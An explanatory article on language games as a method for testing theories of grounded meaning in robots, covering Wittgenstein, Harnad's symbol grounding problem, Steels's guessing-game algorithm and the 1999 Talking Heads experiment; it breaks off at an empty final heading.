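# Language games as a method for testing theories of grounded meaning in robots

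## What is a language game, and which theories of meaning is it used to test?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a language game is a scripted exchange in which one agent uses words to direct another agent to something in a scene that both perceive. Both agents then find out whether the exchange worked and can learn from the outcome. Since the late 1990s, researchers have run such games with cameras, mobile robots, humanoids and simulated agents, mostly to study how words acquire meaning.

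*Language Games for Autonomous Robots* (Steels, 2001) explains language games with an example set at a dinner table. Mary wants the salt and says "salt" to her neighbour, Pierre. The exchange succeeds if Pierre hands her the salt, but if he hands her the water, Mary can see that it has failed. Pierre may have misunderstood the word or, because he is French, never learned it. He may even lack the concept, if he comes from a place where nobody purifies salt into white grains. Mary can point and try again, which gives Pierre a chance to learn the word, the concept or both.

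The robot versions have the same structure, and their parts have fixed names. The *speaker* is the agent that produces the word or phrase, and the *hearer* is the agent that has to act on it. Agents usually swap these roles from game to game. The *context* is the set of objects or events in view, and the *topic* is the one the speaker wants the hearer to identify. At Mary's table, the salt is the topic, and the water is part of the context.

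Whether a description is good depends on the context. In the Talking Heads experiment, which opened to the public in Antwerp in 1999, pairs of robotic cameras looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) points out that "the red one" singles out a red square next to a blue triangle and a green circle, but stops working once someone adds a red triangle.

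A robot has access only to what its own sensors deliver. Its *world model* is the list of objects and measured features that it extracts from those sensors: a patch at this position, so wide, of such a colour. Two robots standing in different places get different numbers for the same block, so their world models never match exactly. In the experiments of *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) the robots never exchange world models or meanings. They exchange a word, a pointing gesture and a signal of success or failure. Without this restriction the game would be a poor test, since a robot that could copy categories out of its partner's memory would reach agreement without any help from words. (When researchers write that a robot "wants" or "guesses" something, they are naming a step in its program.)

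### From Wittgenstein's builders to a robot script

The term "language game" comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) starts from a passage in which Augustine recalls learning to speak by noticing which objects his elders named. Wittgenstein finds in it a picture of language in which the meaning of every word is the object it stands for. This picture suits nouns like "table" but not many other words. Suppose a shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up a colour sample for "red", and counts to five, taking out one apple at each number. No object in the shop is what "five" stands for, so one can only describe what the shopkeeper does with the word.

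Wittgenstein imagines a small language to see more clearly how language works. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein calls such practices "language-games", and he also uses the term for the whole of language and the actions that go with it. He holds that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

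He also explains why pointing cannot establish what a word means. If someone points at two nuts and says "two", the learner may think that "two" is the name of that group of nuts. Only the learner's later use of the word shows how they understood it. Robots face the same problem. If a speaker points at a large blue square and says a new word, the word might mean "large", "blue", "square" or "the one on the left".

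Steels kept two of Wittgenstein's ideas: that a word gets its meaning from its role in an activity, as "queen" does in chess, and that the situation narrows down what a word could mean. He changed much else. Wittgenstein's list of language-games includes giving orders, telling jokes and praying, and he insists that new ones keep appearing, whereas a robot game has a fixed script, two roles and an outcome that someone can check. *Perspective alignment in spatial language* defines language games as "routinised communicative interactions", which fits the robot games but would exclude much of Wittgenstein's list.

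A deeper change is that a roboticist has to program every step that leads to an action, whereas Wittgenstein was content to describe how the shopkeeper acts ("Explanations come to an end somewhere"). Steels says he goes one step further than Wittgenstein by proposing that agents construct their meanings as they play. That is a hypothesis about mechanism, and a robot that plays well supports it more than it supports Wittgenstein's view.

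The robot games most closely resemble the builders' language, which Wittgenstein designed to fit Augustine's description. He added that the description fits only a small part of what people call language. A game about picking out objects can therefore test an account of "slab" or "red", but it is much less useful for testing an account of "five" or "perhaps". Steels accepts that people do many other things with language, and defends the restriction as necessary for a controlled experiment.

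Researchers still use the format. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), two neural-network agents drawn from a population observe the same scene, the speaker utters one symbol, and the listener has to infer which object it refers to. If the listener is wrong, it learns which object was meant. The term also has a looser sense in AI. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) defines a language game as any interaction protocol expressible in code in which players receive and produce language and each gets a score at the end. This definition includes debates between language models. Such a game needs no shared scene, so a high score does not necessarily show how words connect to things.

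### The symbol grounding problem

Classical computer programs manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can read the symbols as being about horses or prices, but the programs would run the same way if nobody did. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of such symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

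His example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains a string of characters with more characters, whose entries contain still more characters, and the search never reaches anything else. Cryptologists can sometimes decipher an unknown language from text, but they already have a first language and experience of the world, both of which a purely symbolic program lacks.

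Harnad drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding any of them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle meant his criticism to cover neural networks as well as symbolic AI, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution.

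The solution Harnad sketched starts with the senses. Feature detectors, mostly learned but some innate, pick out the sensory features that reliably distinguish horses from other things, and the word "horse" names the resulting category. Other words can then be grounded by combining words that are already grounded. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad's behavioural test is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He conceded that passing it would not guarantee that the system has subjective meaning.

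In robotics, *grounding* has come to mean the link between a word or internal symbol and what an agent perceives or does. A camera and some labels are not enough to make that link. Steels gives the example of a fire truck, a bottle of wine and a tomato, which English speakers all call red although they reflect light quite differently. The word does not correspond to a single band of wavelengths, and expectations, context and language itself all affect how people categorize what they see.

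In *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, Steels defines grounding in a way that an engineer can check. A representation (an internal state that stands in for something else) is grounded when the agent has an autonomous process that turns sensor data into the representation and the representation into action. A symbol is grounded when its representation is grounded. This standard is looser than Harnad's. Steels remarks that a pocket calculator's representations are trivially grounded, because pressing a button directly activates the internal state for a number. By Harnad's standard, the numerals on the display would presumably still get their meaning from the person reading them. Philosophers have since disputed which version of the symbol grounding problem matters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) examines Steels's and Luciano Floridi's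 versions and proposes another.

### Three accounts of where concepts come from

Mary and Pierre can succeed only if each has some concept of salt and the two concepts are similar enough for the purpose. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme use colour as their example and give three explanations of how a population comes to share concepts. Each explanation also suggests a way to build robots.

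On the nativist account, people are born with the same basic perceptual concepts, and a child learning a language only has to learn their names. Natural selection must then have produced the neural circuits that do the categorising. An engineer who follows this account would give each agent an artificial genome that determines its categories, and use simulated evolution to select the agents that communicate well.

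Empiricists hold that individuals induce their concepts from experience. In this view, people arrive at similar categories because they have similar senses, learning mechanisms and surroundings, and these categories reflect the statistical structure of the world. People learn words afterwards, as labels for the categories. A robot built on this theory uses a neural network or clustering algorithm to find categories in its sensor data, and a separate process to name them. Steels and Belpaeme cite Harnad among those who think people acquire perceptual concepts before language and independently of it.

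Culturalists think that bodies and surroundings aren't enough to determine which categories people form. English speakers separate blue from green, while many other cultures put both in one category, and either choice would work. In the culturalist view, concepts and words develop together through communication, because speakers learn something from each success or failure about how others divide up the world. The obvious objection is that a population seems to need a shared category before anyone can name it. A robot built on the culturalist view therefore needs a way to adjust both its categories and its words after each exchange.

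Theories of meaning disagree mainly about whether language has any causal influence on concepts. Nativist and empiricist accounts can both do without such influence. Steels takes a side in this dispute. The VUB Artificial Intelligence Lab's Talking Heads project page, *How do words get their meanings?*, rejects both innate meanings and step-by-step induction from examples before describing the experiment. He prefers a mechanism closer to biological selection than to induction, in which agents create new distinctions more or less at random, keep those that prove useful in games, and discard the rest. A language game supplies exactly the feedback this mechanism needs, so a fair test must give agents built on the rival accounts the same task and senses.

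### What "validate" can mean

*Grounding Dynamic Spatial Relations for Embodied (Robot) Interaction* (Spranger, Suchan and colleagues, 2016) counts language games among the "key methodologies for research and validation of theories of grounding". Their value for research is easy to accept, but whether they validate a theory depends on the standard used, and the literature contains at least three standards.

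The least demanding claim to test is sufficiency, meaning that a mechanism does the job once built. Spranger and colleagues tested this with two humanoid robots that watch two scenes, in only one of which a block crosses a red patch on the floor. The speaker describes one of the scenes in English, and the hearer signals which scene it thinks the sentence describes. Because the researchers supplied the grammar and the spatial concepts, a correct choice shows that this combination of vision, spatial reasoning and grammar can connect "across the red region" with a real movement, but not how anyone learns the phrase. The Talking Heads page describes a similar test with a harder task, which is whether the agents' mechanisms are "sufficient to generate adequate languages". Sufficiency is worth establishing because, as Steels complains, early cognitive modellers expected people to take it on faith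 that their designs would run at all. However, several different mechanisms may suffice for the same task.

Showing that one mechanism outperforms another is a stronger result than showing that a single robot works, because it can count against a theory. Steels and Belpaeme built models inspired by each of the three accounts, gave the agents the same model of colour perception and the same type of neural network, and compared how they behaved. Such a comparison is only as good as the programs that represent each account, because a weak implementation can make a sound theory look wrong. Steels and Belpaeme say they take no stance on which account is true of human beings.

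Robot experiments alone cannot show whether people use the mechanism. Steels compares them to a computer animation of planets circling the sun, which is not evidence that real planets move that way until someone checks it against observations. In his 1999 text, he left such checks on cognition for the future. Yet he also credits the public's response in Antwerp with helping to "validate many aspects of the theories", so the meaning of "validate" changes even within one book.

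A mechanism can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005), a commentary on Steels and Belpaeme, praises their modelling but objects that agents in the guessing game learn words fast, while children learn colour words slowly. The commentary reports that cross-situational learning matches the data on children better. In this kind of learning, a learner works out a word's meaning by comparing the many contexts in which it occurs.

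In *Language and the game of life*, Harnad (2005) argues that language evolved because it let people acquire new categories by instruction, without the trial and error that other species depend on. He objects to the task itself, in which agents looking at the same objects tell one another which one they have in mind, because he does not think language evolved for that purpose. If he is right, even a robot that learned names exactly as children do would model only a minor part of what language is for.

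## How do two agents play a game and learn from it?

Mary's request for the salt is an instance of the *guessing game*, in which the speaker gives a verbal hint and the hearer has to work out which object it fits. The 2001 article by Steels that uses this example also gives a simplified algorithm for the game, in which each utterance is one word. Every agent has its own lexicon, and no central program keeps a shared one. Each entry in a lexicon pairs a representation *r* (for instance, the category "dark") with a symbol *s* (the word) and has a score *k* that reflects how well the pairing has worked in past games.

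Agents played this game through cameras in the 1999 Talking Heads experiment. In his book on the experiment, Steels gives the measurements behind individual games, so a reader can follow a game from the camera image to the word.

### What the agents see

A game begins when the control program picks two agents at random, loads them into the two cameras and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. The speaker's camera turns at random until it finds a part of the whiteboard with at least two clear shapes, which become the context. The speaker transmits the point it is facing, and the hearer turns its camera there. Each agent then divides its own image into segments, ideally one per shape, and the speaker picks one segment as the topic.

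For every segment, the agent measures features such as horizontal position, height, width, area and greyness. Each feature is a *sensory channel*. Since features such as position and greyness are measured in different units, the agent rescales each channel to run from 0 to 1. A raw value *x* becomes (*x* − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values the channel can take. In an image 320 pixels wide, a shape centred on pixel 200 gets a horizontal position of 200/320, or 0.625.

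The agent next works out which channels make the topic stand out. The *saliency* of a channel is the distance between the topic's value and the closest value among the other objects. In one of Steels's scenes, the topic is a rectangle with a greyness of 0.97, much darker than the other two rectangles, which have 0.19 and 0.22. The saliency of greyness is therefore 0.97 − 0.22 = 0.75. Width has a saliency of 0.39, and area has only 0.06 because one of the other rectangles is almost the same size as the topic. The agent chooses greyness, much as a person would probably say "the dark one".

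Saliency also makes the hearer's task easier. If the speaker says an unknown word and points at the dark rectangle, a hearer that looks for the most salient channel will probably guess that the word has to do with darkness. Steels controlled the difficulty of his simulations by changing which channels the agents considered. In the easy simulations, they considered only the most salient channel. In the harder ones, they considered every channel whose saliency was above some threshold, so the hearer had several plausible guesses.

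After computing saliency, the agent rescales most channels a second time, using the lowest and highest values in the scene. If the shapes in view are between 500 and 700 units high, 500 becomes 0 and 700 becomes 1. This *context scaling* makes a shape count as tall when its neighbours are short. It has to come after the saliency calculation because it stretches even tiny differences across the full range from 0 to 1. The agent doesn't apply it to colour channels, since colour categories work better on the original values.

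### How categories grow

The speaker now has to *conceptualise* the topic, which means finding a category, or a combination of categories, that is true of the topic and of nothing else in the context. The agents do this with *discrimination trees*. Each tree splits the range of one channel in half. The greyness tree, for example, begins with one category for values from 0 to 0.5 ("light") and another for values from 0.5 to 1 ("dark"), and can keep splitting each half in the same way. The English labels are only for human readers.

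Suppose three objects have greyness values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, and the topic is the first. The top split, at 0.5, puts the 0.4 object in the light half and the other two in the dark half. The next split, at 0.75, separates those two, so the agent stops there and uses "between 0.5 and 0.75" as its category. When no single category is enough, the agent can combine two. In one simulated scene, "short" fitted a triangle and a square, and "wide" fitted the same triangle and a second triangle, so only the first triangle fitted both.

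An agent's *discriminative success* is the share of attempts in which it finds a distinguishing category. Researchers can measure it with a single agent and no words. *Communicative success* is the share of games in which the hearer picks the topic the speaker intended, so it requires two agents. An agent with perfect discriminative success can still communicate badly if its partner does not know its words.

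New agents have no trees. When an agent fails to distinguish a topic, it may split one of the categories it has recently applied, without checking whether the split would have solved the problem. The more often it fails, the faster its trees grow. The agent also removes categories that it seldom uses or that seldom succeed. It prunes more when it is doing well, which gives new categories time to prove useful. In a simulation with 3 to 6 shapes per scene, one agent's discriminative success rose to 100% within 500 games.

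The trees also adapt to what the agent encounters. Steels first showed a simulated agent only rectangles of the same shade, and its greyness tree did not develop. After he added other shapes and made greyness informative, the tree began to grow.

This procedure reflects an argument against learning categories by induction. Steels argues that large objects have very little in common, since almost anything is large next to something smaller. A learner would therefore take a long time to find a shared property by searching through examples. His agents look for differences instead, and the resulting categories apply widely from the start. In one early game between two cameras, the hearer learned the word "gofubo" for the right-hand circle of a pair. Two games later, the agents successfully used the same word for one of two blue rectangles that stood much farther apart.

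Some of this generality comes from the designer, though. When a scene contains only two objects, context scaling sets one to 0 and the other to 1 on any channel where they differ, so the first split always separates them. The agents discover which distinctions are useful, but only among those possible with the sensory channels that Steels programmed in advance.

### From a category to a word and back

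Once the speaker has a category, it looks up the words for that category in its lexicon and picks the one with the highest score. In the worked example in Steels's 2001 article, a speaker had three words for a shade of blue and chose "Xagadude", which had a score of 0.1, over two others with scores of 0.0. A speaker with no word for its category makes one up from random syllables.

Several categories often fit the same topic, and the agent's lexicon helps it choose between them. One simulated speaker could have distinguished a rectangle as "short" or "dark", and chose "short" because it already had a word for that category, "mibati". Each category also has a score, which is the share of games using it that succeeded. Categories that never get a successful word score badly and may eventually disappear. Through this feedback, language influences concepts, as culturalists believe.

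The hearer receives the word without errors, because the Talking Heads transmit it directly and speak it aloud only for the human audience. The hearer looks up the meanings it has stored for the word and applies each one to its own view of the scene. If a meaning fits exactly one object, the hearer takes that object to be the topic. If different meanings lead to different objects, it uses the one with the highest score. It then "points" by turning its camera towards the object, and the speaker either confirms the choice or points to the correct object.

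In the scene with the dark rectangle, this all went smoothly. Both agents had stored "pokuneso" for the dark half of the greyness channel, and the hearer chose the right rectangle. Agents learn new words mainly from games that fail, such as game 126 in a series between two physical cameras. Until shortly before this game, the board had not shown the agents any scene in which width or height mattered. The experimenters then put up shapes with clearly different widths, and the speaker got these measurements:

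| Channel | Topic | Other object | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Area | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Vertical position | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Height | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Horizontal position | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The two objects differed by no more than 0.03 on each of the three colour channels, so width was the most salient channel. The topic's width of 0.42 would have fallen in the lower half of the channel, but context scaling raised it to 1 and lowered the other object's width to 0. The speaker therefore categorised the topic as "wide". It had no word for this category, so it coined "vaviwumu". The hearer signalled that it did not know the word. After the speaker pointed to the topic, the hearer conceptualised it from its own point of view, also arrived at "wide", and stored "vaviwumu" with that meaning. By game 200 both agents gave the link between the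 word and its meaning a score of 0.5.

In game 126, a simulated game with several salient channels, a speaker coined "puxazi" for a square because the square was in the upper half of the scene. The hearer learned which object the speaker had in mind but not what the word meant, and it stored the word as "light". A few games later, the speaker used "puxazi" for a triangle in a scene with two light objects. The hearer could not tell which one to choose, so the speaker pointed, and the hearer stored "tall" as a second meaning, which was also wrong.

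A hearer can also fail earlier, when its trees have no category that distinguishes the object the speaker is pointing at. It then cannot store the word, but the failure makes its trees grow, so it may learn the word next time. Steels says that research on children inspired this design, but that the design is not a realistic model of how children learn language.

### How one word wins

Agents end up with several words for the same meaning because they invent words independently, and with several meanings for the same word because they guess meanings. They resolve these conflicts through *lateral inhibition*, in which both agents, after a successful game, raise the score of the link they used and lower the scores of its competitors.

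When a game succeeds, the speaker lowers the scores of other words for the same meaning, which gets rid of synonyms, and the hearer lowers the scores of other meanings of the same word, which gets rid of ambiguity. If the game fails, both agents lower the score of the link they used. In the simulation with "puxazi", the word still meant both "light" and "tall" after 30 games, but by game 200 "light" was its only established meaning.

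The Talking Heads used fixed steps, adding or subtracting 0.1 and keeping scores between 0 and 1. Later work with humanoid robots used a proportional rule with a rate of 0.2, in which a successful link moves from *s* to 0.8*s* + 0.2 and each competitor moves from *s* to 0.8*s*. Suppose a speaker has two words for "dark", each with a score of 0.5, and happens to use the first one successfully. The first word rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the second falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The speaker will now choose the first word the next time it wants to say "dark", which gives that word another chance to succeed. If it keeps succeeding, the scores develop as follows:

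| Successes in a row | First word, steps of 0.1 | Second word, steps of 0.1 | First word, rate 0.2 | Second word, rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.744 | 0.256 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.836 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Under the proportional rule, the second word's score after *n* successes is 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, and the first word's score is 1 minus that number. Neither score reaches 0 or 1. Unexpected results change the scores more than expected ones. After five rounds, another success would raise the first word's score by only 0.033. But if the agent then heard a partner use the second word successfully, that word's score would roughly double, from 0.164 to 0.331.

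A whole population settles on the same word because each agent's success depends on what the others say. A word that slightly more agents prefer succeeds slightly more often, so its scores rise and still more agents come to prefer it.

Loetzsch's thesis *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, submitted in 2013, followed this process in a simulation with ten agents and ten objects. New words started with a score of 0.5, scores changed in steps of 0.1, and agents deleted any word whose score fell to 0. The agents invented six words for one of the objects. Two of them, "sezeba" and "bukopa", competed until about game 1,000, and "bukopa" was gone by about game 1,800. One agent lost the winning word for about a hundred games before relearning it from the others. Over ten runs, the average agent's lexicon grew to about 22 words and then shrank to 10, one for each object. Communicative success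 reached 80% after 600 games and 100% after about 1,500.

These agents had an easy task because they all shared the same ten ready-made meanings and could not misunderstand a word they knew. Loetzsch concludes that the usual method of storing guesses and letting them compete does not scale well when words have uncertain meanings and the agents are physical robots.

### Naming, describing and acting

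Researchers have developed several versions of the game, which differ most in what the hearer has to do. Loetzsch's simulation is a *naming game*, the least demanding version, in which the hearer only has to know which object a name belongs to. It is useful for studying how a convention spreads, but in simulation it does not test grounding, because the programmer supplies the meanings. On physical robots even naming becomes difficult, since an agent has to recognise that two different views show the same object.

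The guessing game adds the problem of working out a word's meaning from the object alone, while a *description game* also requires combining several meanings. Steels and his colleagues ran a colour version of the description game on Sony's QRIO humanoid robots, which referred to colour samples with phrases such as "very green". According to Steels, only about 10 to 15% of the colour descriptions people use are basic colour terms on their own. To interpret "very green", the hearer has to retrieve its prototype of green (a stored typical example) and judge how close each sample comes to it. It therefore needs some grammar to work out how the words fit together.

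In an *action game*, the speaker names a posture and the hearer has to adopt it. This tests how meaning is grounded in action more fully than the guessing game, in which the hearer only has to point.

Before the action game, an experimenter moved each QRIO robot's limbs while the robot recorded the movements. The robot then performed the postures in front of a mirror to learn what each one looked like. Because all the robots had the same body, each could use these images to recognise the others' postures, after correcting for the angle of view. The agents then developed words for the postures with the same scoring method as in the naming game. With ten agents and ten postures, communicative success passed 90% after 1,000 games and reached 100% after about 2,000. The identical bodies made this much easier, since a robot could not simply use its own mirror image to recognise the postures of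 a partner with longer arms or a different number of joints.

The game also works with more than one method of forming categories. In experiments with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, a person said "look", held up a ball and named it. The robot repeated the word as a question and waited for a "yes" before storing it. Steels reports that AIBO compared each new image with stored views of objects instead of using discrimination trees.

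### The Babel toolkit

A working game needs software for vision, categories, language and scheduling who plays whom, and a weakness in any of these can spoil the result. Many experiments in this tradition use a toolkit called Babel, which Angus McIntyre first wrote in the late 1990s. Later versions added modules for meaning and grammar. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) presents a version that also has a standard interface to robots, so a researcher can write "point" or "speak" in a script without programming the motors of a particular machine.

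Babel divides each game into three levels:

- The *sensorimotor level* covers everything that involves the robot's body: taking a picture, building the world model, speaking, listening, pointing and nodding.
- At the *conceptual level*, the speaker chooses a topic and finds a meaning for it, and the hearer applies a meaning to its own world model. A module called Incremental Recruitment Language treats each meaning as a small program that the robot can run on what it sees.
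- The *language level* translates between meanings and utterances. It uses Fluid Construction Grammar, in which each rule, or construction, pairs a form with a meaning and has a score.

Nevens and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit with a colour game in which two Nao robots, which are small humanoids, stand in front of a few toy monsters. Five software agents take turns using the two bodies. Suppose the speaker has to refer to a green monster and has no colour categories yet. It stores the colour it measures, with RGB values of (7, 246, 9), as the prototype of a new category, invents the word "fusemo" and gives the link between the word and the category a score of 0.5. The hearer does not have the word in its vocabulary, so the speaker points to the monster. The hearer measures the monster's colour as (5, 243, 2) and links "fusemo" to a category of its own.

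In later games, an agent reuses a category if the topic is the object closest to that category's prototype, and otherwise creates a new one. After each success, both agents strengthen the link they used, weaken competing links and move their prototypes slightly towards the colour they just saw. Without these adjustments, the agents' categories would not align and their vocabularies would grow very large.

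Nevens and colleagues show one run with six monsters, three in view per game. Communicative success rose from 0 to 1 over 250 games. The average agent had six categories after just over 100 games, and its vocabulary grew to 13 words before falling to six. One agent first used "ponuro" only for bluish objects, later also linked it to a reddish category, and finally dropped it when the population settled on other words for both. The test is easy because the six colours are clearly different, and the run serves as a tutorial example. But the code is public and includes a simulator, so people without a robot can change a rule, such as how much a competitor loses, and see whether the agents still reach agreement.

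## Can a shared vocabulary grow from what cameras see?

The game with toy monsters is a small tutorial version of the Talking Heads experiment, which Steels and his team had started twenty years earlier. From 1999 onwards, thousands of agents played guessing games in several cities, and members of the public could create agents and teach them words. The agents began with no categories or words, so Talking Heads was a *formation experiment*, in which a population builds a vocabulary from nothing. In an *acquisition experiment*, a learner instead picks up an existing vocabulary from a tutor.

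Building thousands of robots was not feasible, so Steels separated the agents from their bodies. Each agent was a program that travelled over the internet to a site with two cameras, played there and moved on with what it had learned. One pair of cameras could therefore serve a large population, although only two agents could use them at a time. Both agents had to be at the same site, in front of the same whiteboard, and a complete game took almost a minute.

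### Removing the idealisations one by one

When a game between real cameras fails, the fault may lie in the vision, the categories, the words or the pointing. Steels therefore built the system in stages. He used standard computer-vision methods for perception. He then tested categorisation and naming separately, each time assuming that everything else worked perfectly, and compared these assumptions to scaffolding. Later stages took the scaffolding away:

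| Stage | What the agents had to work out | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Categorisation alone | Categories that single out a topic | Simulated shapes with exact measurements |
| Naming alone | Words | A shared set of meanings, and agreement on which one applied in each game |
| Categorisation and naming | Categories and words | The same simulated view for both agents |
| Cameras | Categories and words, each from the agent's own image | The sensory channels, the script of the game and error-free transmission of words |

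Steels also made the whole game easier or harder by changing four things: the number of agents and how often they came and went; the complexity of the scenes and how far the agents' views differed; the complexity of the meanings and grammar; and the noise in the transmission of words. The team began with easy conditions and made them harder only when communicative success was rising. When success collapsed, which Steels says happened often, they went back a step.

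This method lets researchers see the effect of each difficulty. In one simulation, a newcomer with no words joined ten agents that had already built a lexicon. After playing about 100 games, the newcomer had learned most of the common words, and these had replaced the ones it invented early on. It still misunderstood some words, such as the group's word for "top", which it took to mean "thin". So a vocabulary can survive a growing population if newcomers have time to learn it.

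Moving from simulation to cameras introduced a new kind of failure. In game 127 of the series between two cameras, the speaker said "puxedu", which both agents understood as "green". The speaker's camera had picked out two objects, one of them green, but the hearer's had picked out three, two of them green, so the hearer could not tell which was the topic. After the speaker pointed, the hearer stored "wide" as another meaning of "puxedu". In a different game, one camera could not distinguish a yellow circle from the white background because the light reflected differently from that angle.

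Even so, the two agents developed words for left, right, up, down, wide, large and several colours. Steels reports that their success over 500 games was much like that in simulation, except that more games failed after the vocabulary was in place. It is harder to tell how the vocabulary developed, because his tables for game 200 and game 500 are identical, including every score, presumably by mistake.

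### Adding objects to the board

In a larger controlled run, twenty agents took turns using two cameras at a single site and played 35,000 games. They had only four sensory channels (red, green, blue and greyness), so they could not describe an object by its size or position. The agents built a working vocabulary within the first 1,000 games. The experimenters then made the board more complex after every 5,000 games by adding or rearranging shapes, but introduced no new objects in the last 15,000.

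Communicative success dropped each time the board became more complex, then recovered as the agents coined words or formed categories. The agents coped more easily as the run went on, because they often already had categories that suited the new objects and their words had become less ambiguous. The recoveries are better evidence of grounding than a high score on a fixed board would be, because there the agents could have succeeded by learning a label for each object. Such labels would have been of little use when new objects appeared.

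The experimenters' changes could also displace an established word. At first, most agents used "xu" for a certain range of green. One agent coined "fepi" for the same range in game 328, but it had little success. Around game 5,000, two objects with shades in that range began to appear on the board. "Xu" fitted both, so it failed whenever they appeared together, and the agents switched to two narrower words, "pasi" and "rimebi".

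A general word for green was still useful when only one of the objects was in view, but "xu" fell out of use even then. Some agents had also linked it to categories on the red and blue channels, which led to more failures. "Fepi" had hardly any rival meanings, and it replaced "xu". The agents only raised and lowered scores after each game, and had no way of knowing that "fepi" was less ambiguous.

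### The first public run

The first public run opened on 27 June 1999 at Laboratorium, an exhibition of art and science in Antwerp. Steels's laboratories in Brussels and Paris also had cameras. Anyone could use the website to create and name an agent and send it on a tour of the sites. Owners could also teach their agents words by playing games with them using recorded images. The website showed people what the agents said but not what they meant by it, because the team wanted users to work out the language for themselves.

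Early in the run, on 28 June, Steels inspected the Paris site and called the error rate "distressing". The cameras were so badly calibrated that agents misread each other's pointing, and the vision software treated patches of reflected light as objects. Steels also wrote that the scenes were too complicated for even humans to play the game with them. He replaced them with much simpler ones and asked the other sites to do the same.

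He and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan then found a serious bug in the feedback. The hearer's routine for identifying the object the speaker pointed at did not work at all. They fixed this on 29 June, along with an error in the scaling of measurements. By that evening, agents in Paris were quickly building a vocabulary, and the next day they had words for left, right, up and down.

The team had changed the scenes, the lighting and several parts of the software within two days, so the recovery is not clear evidence that agents need reliable feedback, and we cannot tell which change mattered most. The experiment shows that agents can build a vocabulary from simpler scenes chosen to suit them, but not whether they could have done so with the original ones.

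Over about four months, the agents played 400,000 games and the population grew to just under 2,000, so each agent took part in about 400 games on average. Communicative success was mostly between 70% and 80%, but it occasionally fell sharply when a site had problems such as bad light. For comparison, a hearer that chose at random among three shapes would be right a third of the time. Some failures were unavoidable because new agents kept arriving with no words.

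The run produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts. Many of the words were short-lived, partly because some users created agents and then stopped sending them to games. About 100 words formed a stable core, and just eight made up about 80% of all use:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| gorewa | top |
| down | bottom |
| wogglesplat | left |
| sesubipu | right |
| rouge | red |
| kazozo | green |
| wegirira | blue |
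| empty | light |

In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues explain why words for colour and position did so well. A word spreads only if it works at different sites and from different angles. Agents also formed categories based on subtle differences in light, but these rarely spread because the light changed with the point of view. The experimenters' choice of scenes probably contributed too. Steels notes that the agents performed more reliably when the board had clear examples of up, down, left, right and different colours, which are nearly the same as the meanings of the eight words.

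The table also shows how much the public contributed. "Down", "rouge" and "empty" are human words. "Wogglesplat" lacks the regular alternation of consonants and vowels found in the agents' own inventions, so a person probably made it up. Steels also intervened on 30 June, when he noticed that agents were apparently using "green" to mean red and began teaching his own agents to say "rouge" instead.

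If half of the most common words came from people, the run was not purely a formation experiment. It still tested whether a population could settle on one of many competing words and attach it to categories the agents had formed themselves. Teaching a word did not guarantee that it would win, since users also taught their agents "gauche" and "links", the French and Dutch words for "left", and both lost to "wogglesplat".

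The published figures are good enough to show that a vocabulary formed and lasted for months, but not to compare one version of the mechanism with another. Steels's 2001 article gives a total of close to half a million games in three months and a stable core of 300 words, not 100. The two counts of core words may use different thresholds for how often a word had to occur, but he does not explain the difference. The success graph in his book covers only about 190,000 games, less than half the run. Steels admits that keeping the experiment going prevented "more adequate data gathering and analysis".

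### What happened to "droite"

Users could not see which categories their agents had linked to a word, so users' words could change meaning as they spread. A French speaker introduced "droite", which means "to the right". As with "puxazi", hearers had to guess the meaning, since an object on the right of the board could also be blue, short or near the bottom. In about the first 90,000 games, agents linked "droite" to at least seven categories, including ones for blueness, lightness and height.

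The most common meaning was at first "to the right", then a vertical position, and finally "very much to the right". Steels infers that the boards showed objects that fitted both the horizontal and the vertical meaning. He describes the vertical meaning as "up" in one place and "at the bottom" in another. The second is more likely, since agents linked the word "down" to the same half of the vertical channel.

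"Droite" thus ended up close to its French meaning, although no agent had access to what the French speaker meant. The final category was narrower than the French word, covering only the rightmost quarter of the horizontal scale. Because of context scaling, this difference doesn't matter in a scene with only two objects.

Words the agents invented changed in similar ways. "Bozopite" meant "large" to some agents and "wide" to others, and the two meanings coexisted for a long time because large shapes are usually wide. The meaning "large" became dominant only after the boards had shown enough shapes that were one but not the other, such as very tall, narrow ones. The meaning an agent learns therefore depends on the scenes it sees as well as on the learning rule.

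### Trains, crowds and hackers

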